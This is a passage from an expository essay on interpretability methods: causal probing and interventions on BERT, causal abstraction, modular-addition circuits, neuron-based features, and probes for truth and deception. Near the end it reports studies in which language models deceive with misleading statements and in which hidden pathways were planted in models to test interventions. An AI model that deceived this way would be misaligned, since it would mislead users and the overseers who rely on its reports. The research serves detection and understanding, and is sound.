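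That correlation is weak evidence, because with six properties even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant. The damage is also hard to compare between properties. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them ruins the network. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by only 5 points more than removing the same number of random directions, while for detailed parts of speech the difference was 44 points. When the team hid the words from BERT, as its training does, removing dependency labels and removing random directions both cut accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%. By the team's own standard, this gives no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels when the words are hidden.

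The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is better, because its errors are the kind we would expect if it did. When the words were hidden, removing information about coarse parts of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced *and* with "rotate" and *a* with "final". There are few conjunctions and articles, so knowing that one belongs in a gap nearly determines the word, whereas knowing that a noun belongs there leaves thousands of candidates.

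The result for phrases applies only to the last layer with the words visible, where BERT's computation is almost complete. With the words hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points at the last layer, and removal did more damage in the middle layers. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and continue to represent them after it has stopped using them.

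### Counting squares and rectangles

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* compared decoding with patching inside one 12-layer network. The network had learned to count one to ten black shapes in an image and made no errors. It has a separate activation for each small region of the image, plus a summary activation from which it computes its answer.

One image contains a square and a rectangle, and another contains only the square, in the same place. If the square's activation describes only the square, copying it from the network's run on the first image into its run on the second should make no difference. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. The square's activation must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image, although linear probes could not read the count accurately from the shapes'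 activations in those layers.

Probe accuracy was above 90% in the final layers, even though patching the shapes there had no effect. Patching the shapes in the output of the very last layer could not have had an effect, because the network takes its answer from the summary alone. Probes could read the count from the summary with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the summary changed the answer only near the end. A plausible reason is that later layers were still writing to the summary and overwrote the patch.

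The finding that readable activations had no effect is the more secure of the two. The probes that did badly in the middle layers were trained on only 750 images and had to distinguish ten counts, while the patch only had to change the answer by one. An activation that encoded "more than one shape" would be enough for the patch to work, but a probe reading it would score poorly. Further patches fit this reading. When one image had four shapes and the other had one, copying the activations of three shapes never raised the answer to 4.

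### Subject number in verb agreement

In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) found that BERT does seem to use a linear encoding of subject number. They gave it sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy" with the main verb hidden, and checked whether it preferred *is* or *are*.

They found directions for number in the same way as Elazar and colleagues, by training one probe after another. But instead of only removing the number, they tried to reverse it. If $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the directions, the edited activation is

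$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} (b_j \cdot h)\,b_j$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the activation's components along these directions, while $\alpha = 2$ reverses their signs, which should turn a plural activation into a singular one.

Reversal is a more demanding test than removal. An edit that merely damages BERT should reduce its accuracy to chance, which is 50%. Accuracy falls well below 50% only if the edit makes BERT consistently choose the wrong verb. When Hao and Linzen edited every word's activation at layer 8, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. They found much the same in 25 other versions of BERT, each trained from a different random start.

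To check for side effects, they edited words that have no number, such as *that*, and BERT predicted these words as well as before. Editing them along eight random directions made BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, about 53 times higher. This control is weaker than it seems because the size of the edit depends on how much of the activation already lies along the chosen directions, so the edit may hardly have changed the activations of words without number.

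Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) give evidence of necessity in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. When they removed grammatical number from BERT's activations on Wikipedia sentences, its accuracy on agreement dropped. They also found that BERT encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs. Removing the verb directions from a noun did no harm, and neither did removing the noun directions from the hidden verb. These edits also serve as a control for damage caused by the editing itself.

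The damage also depended on the layer. Removing number from the noun hurt BERT only up to layer 8, and removing it from the hidden verb hurt only after layer 9. The information seems to move from the noun to the verb in between. Yet a probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, including the later ones, where that information no longer affected the verb. So BERT does use grammatical number, but the word at which it uses it depends on the layer.

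### What else the removal takes

The property a researcher wants to remove is usually correlated with others. The subject of a sentence often comes first, for instance, so removing information about which word is the subject may also remove information about word position. If BERT then does worse, the loss of position information may be the cause.

Random directions don't control for the loss of other information along with the label, because they show only that the chosen directions matter more than others. Elazar and colleagues therefore attached the correct label to each activation after the removal and retrained BERT's final step. If the removal had taken out only the label, accuracy should recover. For coarse parts of speech, it rose to 97.3%, above the original 94.1% (retraining adds a few points even without any removal). For dependency labels, it reached only 73.8%, so the removal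 had taken out much more than the labels.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the problem directly. In "The boy with the keys locks the door", an edit to the number of the boy should leave the number of the keys alone. The team trained separate validation probes for the two numbers, on sentences where neither number predicted the other, and used them to score each edit. *Completeness* is how fully the probe for the subject now reports the intended value, and *selectivity* is how little the probe for the other noun changes. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure, of probes rather than edits.) Reliability combines the two:

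$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

At BERT's last layer, the best settings gave:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal along linear directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Reversal with a nonlinear probe (best of three methods) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Removal, the method of amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Removal, a later method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well in every layer. The nonlinear reversals were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and the linear reversal was the most reliable in the last three. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a general trade-off in which a more powerful edit may change the target more fully but also do more collateral damage. In the experiments on BERT, the more reliable edits also had larger effects on agreement. Accuracy was 98.6% before the edits, and the linear reversal made nearly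 every answer wrong.

The validation probes may partly explain the low scores for removal. Every noun in these English sentences is singular or plural, so the probes were never trained on an activation without grammatical number and may still classify one with high confidence. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation and conclude that the problem is the idea of removal more than any one method. BERT's later layers were not trained on such activations either, so their response may not show how they normally work.

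Even the amount of damage depends on the method used to remove a property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiments on BERT with two other methods. All three methods reduced the probes to about the level of guessing, but the original had a much larger impact on the model. Some of the damage in the 2020 results therefore came from the original method itself. A researcher who wants to measure how much a network depends on a property should use the smallest edit that hides it from a probe.

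Researchers can also avoid damaging unrelated information by editing the sentence instead of the activation. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) changed Spanish phrases such as *el programador talentoso* ("the talented programmer") to the feminine *la programadora talentosa* and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Ordinary probes had identified gender from the representation of a whole sentence with over 90% accuracy. When the data included the altered sentences, accuracy fell to around 60%, so the probes had relied heavily on words that tend to appear with one gender.

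Editing the sentence guarantees that only the chosen property of the input changes, but it doesn't show which internal state passes the change on to the output. To find that state, a researcher can run the network on both versions of the sentence and patch activations from one run into the other, one layer and one word at a time.

### Spare copies

An edit may have no effect because the network holds another copy of the information. Some of Hao and Linzen's sentences had the form "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where *admires* also shows that the subject is singular. Reversing the number encoded at *author* had no effect on the main verb. Reversing it at both *author* and *admires* had no effect either, because BERT had spread the number to other words.

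In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only *author* shows that the subject is singular. Reversing the number encoded at that word in the first few layers made BERT choose the wrong verb nearly every time. Someone who had tested only sentences with *admires* could have concluded that BERT ignores the subject's number.

Lasri and colleagues found something similar when they blocked attention between words. Blocking it in any single layer had almost no effect. Blocking the verb's direct access to the noun over several layers lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Accuracy fell by up to 40 points when they kept every word from attending to the noun, so most of the information had travelled through other words. Indirect routes may also explain the small effect that Timkey and Linzen found in GPT-2.

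A network can also rebuild what an edit removes. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible. New probes trained on later layers did only 6 to 13 points worse than usual. Removal by projection takes away only what a linear probe can find, and the later layers can recover the property from what is left.

Before concluding that a network doesn't use a property, a researcher should therefore edit all the likely copies together and train new probes on later layers to check that the property hasn't come back. It also helps to test the network on sentences without redundant clues. These checks can't prove that the network doesn't use the property. As Hao and Linzen acknowledge, when an edit fails, the network may still use a linear encoding that the method didn't find.

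### The right answer by the wrong route

A successful edit can also mislead if it puts the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is easy to do. Suppose that all natural activations of some kind have two entries and lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), whose distance from the origin is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the network never produces it naturally.

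They also tested three common kinds of edit on real networks, including patching along the difference between two averages, as in steering. All three moved activations away from the natural ones. This may be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, and the edit adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h+v) = Wh$$

and the layer's output stays the same. But the edit may also activate a pathway that is silent on ordinary inputs. The network then gives the answer the researcher expected, for a reason that never applies when nobody edits it.

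Researchers can't usually tell when an edit has changed a network's answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this possible by planting such pathways in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an edit that pushed activations out of their normal range could switch them on. Three of the four designs were easier to detect, because an active pathway showed up as abnormal activity in single units. After each successful edit, Liu and Chen switched the planted pathway off. If the answer changed back, the edit had worked through that pathway.

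One method Liu and Chen tested, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction along which swapping activations best changes the answer. When the task was to choose *he* or *she* after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that", between 81% and 100% of the method's successes relied mainly on planted pathways of the kinds that are easier to detect. For verb agreement, the share was 7% or less in GPT-2 but up to 76% in the larger models. Because the search rewards only the right answer, it finds whichever pathway produces that answer most easily. Even directions found in the unmodified models often worked through the planted pathways when they pushed the activations far along those directions.

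Rejecting edits that move an activation far from natural ones failed as a safeguard against successes by the wrong route. On the *he* or *she* task, those successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. This may be because a genuine change of answer needs a larger edit than a shortcut does.

Liu and Chen used a better control. They reran each edited calculation while keeping the units in later layers within the range they normally have when the model gives the same answer. If most of the preference for that answer disappears, the edit probably depended on abnormal activity. For the pathways that are easier to detect, this control separated edits that succeeded by the wrong route from genuine successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00. It did much worse (0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models) when each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination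 was abnormal.

In the unmodified models, the test flagged few successes for most methods. For whole-activation patching, steering along a difference of averages, and ordinary alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes depended on abnormal unit activity. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30% of its successes on verb agreement looked suspicious. When Liu and Chen ran the same check on the models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the wrong-route successes of the easier kinds, but at most 2.6% of those that used only abnormal combinations. The low rates in the unmodified models therefore rule out reliance on abnormal unit activity, but not reliance on abnormal combinations.

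Hao and Linzen's reversal would be a good candidate for this control. Their main result used $\alpha = 5$, the strongest setting they tried, which turns a value of 2 along a number direction into −8, whereas an exact reversal would give −2. Weaker edits had smaller effects in the same direction, and the removal experiments suggest that BERT relies on this information, so a hidden pathway is unlikely to explain everything. But the 84.6% measures BERT's behavior after an unusually large edit, not the share of its ordinary choices that depend on these directions.

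How much it matters if an intervention works through a route the model doesn't normally use depends on the claim. An engineer who steers a model towards refusing harmful requests needs the steering to work reliably, and may not care whether the model ever refuses that way without it. But a researcher who steers along a truth probe's direction, and concludes that the model normally uses that direction, has to rule out an abnormal route.

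## Whether the state in use is the theorist's construct

Suppose a researcher has ruled out abnormal routes, and editing a state in GPT-2 still changes which verb it predicts. She then knows that the state matters, but not what to call it. If it separates subjects from other nouns in her test sentences, it may also separate first nouns from later ones, or people who act from the things they act on. When she calls it "subject", she is predicting what it will do in sentences where the subject is not the first noun or does not act.

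Zhang and McCoy's prompts didn't separate the first noun, the surface subject and the agent. These differ in "In the kitchen, the onion was chopped by the chef", where the first noun is *kitchen*, the surface subject is *onion* and the agent is *chef*. If the state picks out *onion* here, and changing the state's value from singular to plural makes GPT-2 prefer *were*, then "surface subject" is a better name for the state than "first noun" or "agent".

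Calling a state by some names implies many more predictions. If a network uses tree distance, then moving any two words closer together in the structural probe's space should affect whatever depends on the link between them. A belief, like the one about cyanide in the soup, has to be able to serve many purposes, so a state that affects only one kind of answer is a poor candidate for a belief, even if it affects that answer reliably.

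### Two ways to add on a clock

A state can also match its description exactly while the network uses it in an unexpected way. Modular addition, in which a sum starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, is a good example. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small network trained on such sums placed the numbers on a circle and added their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 numbers. Some of these networks also placed the numbers on circles and answered every sum correctly, but they did not add the angles.

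A 12-hour clock illustrates the difference. If each number $t$ has the position $(\cos 30t°, \sin 30t°)$, then 7 is at 210°, or (−0.87, −0.5), and 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87).

The clock method adds the angles. 210° + 240° = 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is the position of 3. Since the network has only the coordinates, it has to multiply them:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B = 0.43 - 0.43 = 0$$
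$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1$$

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, so the answer is 3.

The pizza method takes the midpoint of the two positions, which is $(x, y)$ = (−0.68, −0.68). This point is at 225°, halfway between 7 and 8. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, is at 45°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. All pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on this line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which give the same result for both sides:

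$$u = |x| - |y| = 0, \qquad v = \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}} = 0.97$$

The point $(u, v)$ is also at 90°, so the answer is again 3. The trained networks use a more complicated version of this calculation.

Both methods score each possible answer $c$ by how far the result points towards it:

$$\text{clock: } \cos 30°(a+b-c) \qquad \text{pizza: } |\cos 15°(a-b)|\,\cos 30°(a+b-c)$$

The pizza formula is approximate, and its extra factor makes the score depend on how far apart the two numbers are.

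| Sum | Right answer | Its score, clock | Its score, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The pizza method therefore can't compute either sum from this circle alone. The trained networks largely avoid this problem by using several circles, which put different pairs of numbers opposite each other.

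Zhong and colleagues compared a standard network with one whose attention they fixed to give both numbers in a sum equal weight. In the fixed network, the right answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers. When they reduced this network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain distances. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on distance. The fixed network was using the pizza method, and the standard network was using the clock method.

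For each of the fixed network's main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, while the clock formula still explained about 75%. A researcher who thought only of the clock method could easily have mistaken the clock formula for a rough but correct description of the network.

A probe for the numbers' positions would succeed on both networks. An intervention would also succeed, since changing the first number from 7 to 6 changes the answer from 3 to 2 under either method. The circle is therefore decodable and used in both networks, but these tests don't show how each network uses it. Similarly, a listener who recovers the right structure may be relying on heuristics instead of transformations. Unlike the two grammars in Quine's story, the two methods predict different scores, so researchers can tell which one a network uses.

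The fixed network also had three extra circles, on which pairs that were nearly opposite on the main circles were close neighbours. These circles were still visible after training, but on their own they gave only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network relied on them more earlier in training. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles at all.

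Whether the clock and the pizza count as two algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies, for example, that any number from 0 to 11 can be identified from its remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons favours answers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and together the groups single out one answer. At this level of description the two networks do the same thing, but the pizza network still doesn't multiply coordinates to add angles.

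### Testing an algorithm by swapping states

Causal abstraction is a way to make the comparison between a network and an algorithm exact. The researcher writes down an algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from others, and a mapping $\tau$ from the network's states to the values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a state in the network always has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm:

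$$\tau(\text{network after the change}) = \text{algorithm after the matching change}$$

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task psychologists give to children and animals. The task shows two pairs of items, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One plausible algorithm uses the variables $B_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $B_2$ for whether the second does. It outputs "yes" if the two variables have the same value.

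Suppose the first input is two diamonds, then a smiling face and a frowning face. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". The second input is a diamond and a square, then two smiling faces. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "no". We then copy the state that supposedly carries $B_1$ from the second run into the first. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to "yes". Since both original answers are "no", the network can't pass the test by repeating the answer from the other run. The usual score is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

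Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of neurons. The researcher therefore describes the activation in new coordinates, using a reversible map $\phi$, swaps some of those coordinates and translates the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_1) \text{ with some entries taken from } \phi(h_2)\big)$$

An earlier study of a network trained on the task with pairs found no separate groups of neurons for $B_1$ and $B_2$, but after rotating the coordinates, it found states that passed the test. Distributed alignment search, the method Liu and Chen tested, looks for such a rotation.

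### When any algorithm fits

The results depend on which maps a researcher allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be any reversible map, however complicated, a researcher can match any network that solves a task perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. These are plausible for most language models.

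The reason is much the same as in Pimentel and colleagues' argument about perfect probes. If every input produces a distinct activation, the map can in effect identify the input and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can supply an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and produce an output.

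Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice. They used prompts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is *Juana*. The hypothesised algorithm has a variable for the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible map, the swaps gave the predicted answer nearly every time, even in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing about names or giving.

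In a small network trained on the task with pairs, rotations matched the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$ much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which looked like evidence about where the network makes the two comparisons. That evidence disappeared with flexible maps, because the match was then nearly perfect in every layer. An algorithm that computes only the first comparison as a separate step also matched nearly perfectly.

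The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a suitable map. For an algorithm that copies the first item and then works out the answer, even the flexible maps got only about half the swaps right. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were not powerful enough.

### Limiting the maps

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because the network's next layer can easily read anything they find. The experiment with names also provides some evidence for this restriction. During the largest model's training, the score with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for linear maps but said they couldn't justify the inference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have been learning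 part of the task.

Allowing only linear maps could also miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a large language model that requires a non-linear map, but they cite small networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly.

Linear maps can also create a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rule that English doesn't have, in which a man takes *is* and a woman takes *are*. Suppose a state has two entries. The first, $g$, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and has no effect on the verb. The second, $n$, makes the model choose *are* when it is positive. The state is (−1, −1) for one man and (1, −1) for one woman, so the model chooses *is* for both.

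We can also describe the same state by $(g, n-g)$, which is a reversible linear map of $(g, n)$. The man becomes (−1, 0) and the woman (1, −2). If we copy the woman's first entry to the man, he becomes (1, 0). Translating back gives $g = 1$ and $n = 0 + 1 = 1$, so the model chooses *are*. The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, but only because the map ties $g$, which carries gender, to $n$, which controls the verb.

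The team used a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions to find this false rule in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The swaps also worked on test sentences that the team hadn't used to fit the map, so holding back test data is not enough to expose the problem.

The same thing happened with a much more plausible variable. In 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so the usual written method carries a 1 to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B has a state for the carried 1, copying that state from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into the model's run on 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. The team found a linear map that often made such swaps work. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average.

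Two further checks counted against the idea that Llama carries the 1. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas the corresponding directions for real subject-verb agreement were not. The team could also use the information about carrying to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a carried 1 would never do. These checks show that the successful swaps were poor evidence that Llama carries the 1, but they don't show that it adds without carrying, because it may carry the 1 somewhere else or have a spare copy of the state.

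### Demanding new inputs

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that, with unrestricted maps, every network implements every suitable algorithm in a minimal sense, because someone can use the map to control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should also help predict what the network will do with new inputs.

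A child who succeeds with shapes and faces might have a state that stands for "the second pair matches". If she does, and she can tell up arrows from down arrows, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, Geiger and colleagues would say that the state represents sameness only within a limited domain. They cite evidence that using linear maps to find such variables in language models helps predict how the models handle new versions of a task. For instance, a model that judges whether a price lies between two others might be given prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

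The flexible maps for names did badly by this standard. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on another, most of the swaps failed. The map had apparently learned to handle particular names instead of finding a general state for their order.

Requiring new inputs still leaves researchers some choice in how to describe a state, because a network can make mistakes. Suppose a network treats one pair of different faces as the same. A researcher can say that its state represents sameness and is wrong about this pair, or that it perfectly represents a new property, "the same, or this particular pair". The second description fits the network better, but it makes misrepresentation impossible because it includes every error in the definition. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler description may still explain more, for instance if it predicts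 new cases better or if further training tends to correct the error.

This is a sensible answer, but it means that the data don't automatically determine which name is right. As with claims about competence, the researcher has to say in advance which failures would count against the name, and she should choose new inputs for which rival names predict different results. Inputs in Turkish lira test whether a state for "between" depends on the currency, but not whether it stands for "between" or for "close to the middle".

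### Features found without labels

All these methods begin with a construct that a researcher already has in mind. Another approach is to look for structure in the activations first and name it afterwards. Sparse autoencoders do this with a second network, which learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

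Here $b$ is a fixed starting point, $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. Training requires no labels such as "noun" or "subject". People examine the texts that activate a direction and describe it. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of concepts found with such a dictionary.

Researchers turned to these dictionaries largely because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated things in the same ones.

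Recent work has made individual neurons look more promising. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons in a language model's MLP blocks provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. MLP blocks are the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image network that had supplied much of the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were when the design included later improvements and the size and training data stayed the same. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

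Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Their figures for sparsity come from one model, in which keeping only the most active 7.8% of certain neurons for each token raised the prediction error by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error the same. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. So even if every neuron has a clear job, explaining a single prediction may require working out how a great many of them combine.

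In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. The neurons they chose generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

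Neurons have an advantage over the flexible maps for identifying the theorist's construct. A neuron is part of the network, and its contribution to later layers is its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, so researchers don't have to fit a map that might itself compute the algorithm. This solves part of the problem with causal abstraction, but it doesn't show what the neuron represents.

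Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by the passages that activated them most and partly by automated descriptions, with the help of a Claude agent or a similarity search. The neurons existed without labels, but someone looking for "harmful text" still had to decide which descriptions matched it. So the theorist's vocabulary entered through the choice of a neuron instead of the training of a probe.

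When a method finds variables without labels, it can be even less clear what to name them. In simulated systems with non-linear relations, the method in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) recovers the hidden variables only up to an arbitrary one-to-one transformation. Similarly, a thermometer with a scrambled scale would give readings that contain all the information about the temperature, but someone would have to supply the correct scale to convert them to degrees.

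The circles in the networks for modular addition are another example. Researchers saw them without training a probe, by plotting the directions in which the numbers' positions varied most. The natural name for the result, a clock, suggested the wrong operation for some networks. Looking at individual neurons might not have helped, since the paper on the Chinese Remainder Theorem found that neurons in the two kinds of network look much alike once the numbers are relabeled.

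Tigges and colleagues check a neuron's description by testing, among other things, whether it predicts when the neuron fires. This is much better than accepting a description because it sounds right, but the result depends on the texts used in the test. One of their neurons responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes, so a test with few tornadoes would make "Colorado" look like a complete description. Similarly, "subject" and "first noun" would predict almost the same activity in ordinary English, because subjects usually come first. A researcher still needs sentences like the one about the kitchen to choose between them, and she needs to check both when the neuron fires and how it affects the verb.

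## Probes for truth, deception and awareness of being tested

Linguists mostly agree about which noun in a sentence is the subject, so a probe for subjects has reliable labels. Reliable labels are harder to get for truth and deception. Researchers can label "Tripoli is a city in Libya" as true, but they want to know whether the model treats it as true, and they have no independent record of that to check a probe against.

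Theorists also disagree about what such a record would contain. Some philosophers think a system believes something only if it contains a structure that expresses it, such as a sentence in an inner language. Others, following Daniel Dennett, think a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had that belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) side with Dennett in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. In their view, an explicit representation may be sufficient for a belief but isn't necessary, so a model could believe something that no probe can find.

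Deception is just as hard to define. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a reply as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. They note that people usually also require an intention to deceive, which would exclude an actor who announces that he is the king of Denmark. A true statement can also deceive, as when a seller says that a car has had only one owner and leaves out that the owner was a taxi company. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe for false statements could miss such cases even if it worked perfectly.

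Nobody can observe a model's beliefs or intentions directly, so experimenters take their labels from the scenarios they set up. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This rule is sensible, but a probe trained on these labels may have learned to detect the instruction.

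### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of Facebook's language model OPT-6.7B, and the probes did well when tested on subjects left out of their training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got accuracies between 69% and 97%, depending on the subject and layer. They then added the word *not* to some of the statements.

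| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have given 50%. The probes did worse because they often called statements like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" true, as if the *not* weren't there. A probe that always ignored *not* would have got about 17% right at the last layer (100 − 82.6), so these probes responded to the word but didn't handle it correctly. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, which helped only a little.

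Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels in 2022. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ and trains a probe $p$ to make this quantity small:

$$\big(1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\big)^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both scores 0.25, one that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.16, and one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 scores 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards probabilities near 0 and 1, even if the model is uncertain.

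Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%, and slightly better than the models' own answers. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple statements and their negations, the probes scored very well on the formula but were only 50% to 57% accurate. The last-layer probe had learned to detect negation, since its average output was 0.97 for statements without *not* and 0.04 for those with it, although only about half of each were true.

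Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better way of preparing the activations would probably fix this. They had also used simpler sentences than the film reviews in the original training data. But the formula has a deeper problem, because many properties other than truth satisfy it. For any property $P$,

$$\Pr(x \text{ is true and has } P)+\Pr(x \text{ is false or lacks } P)=1.$$

A probe for "true and commonly believed" could therefore do as well as a probe for "true".

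Even with labelled statements, a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting something else. Researchers can train and test a probe only on statements they are sure are true or false, which rules out "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the minimum wage. Most of the true statements that remain are also widely believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists, so a probe for any of these properties would look like a truth probe.

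Researchers could separate truth from common belief by including popular misconceptions in the dataset. But a model trained on thousands of repetitions of a misconception may represent it as true. If the probe then classifies the misconception as true, it may be tracking common belief, or it may be correctly detecting that the model represents the misconception as true. Swapping the nouns settled a similar question about grammatical subjects because the correct label was never in doubt.

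### From an accurate probe to a belief

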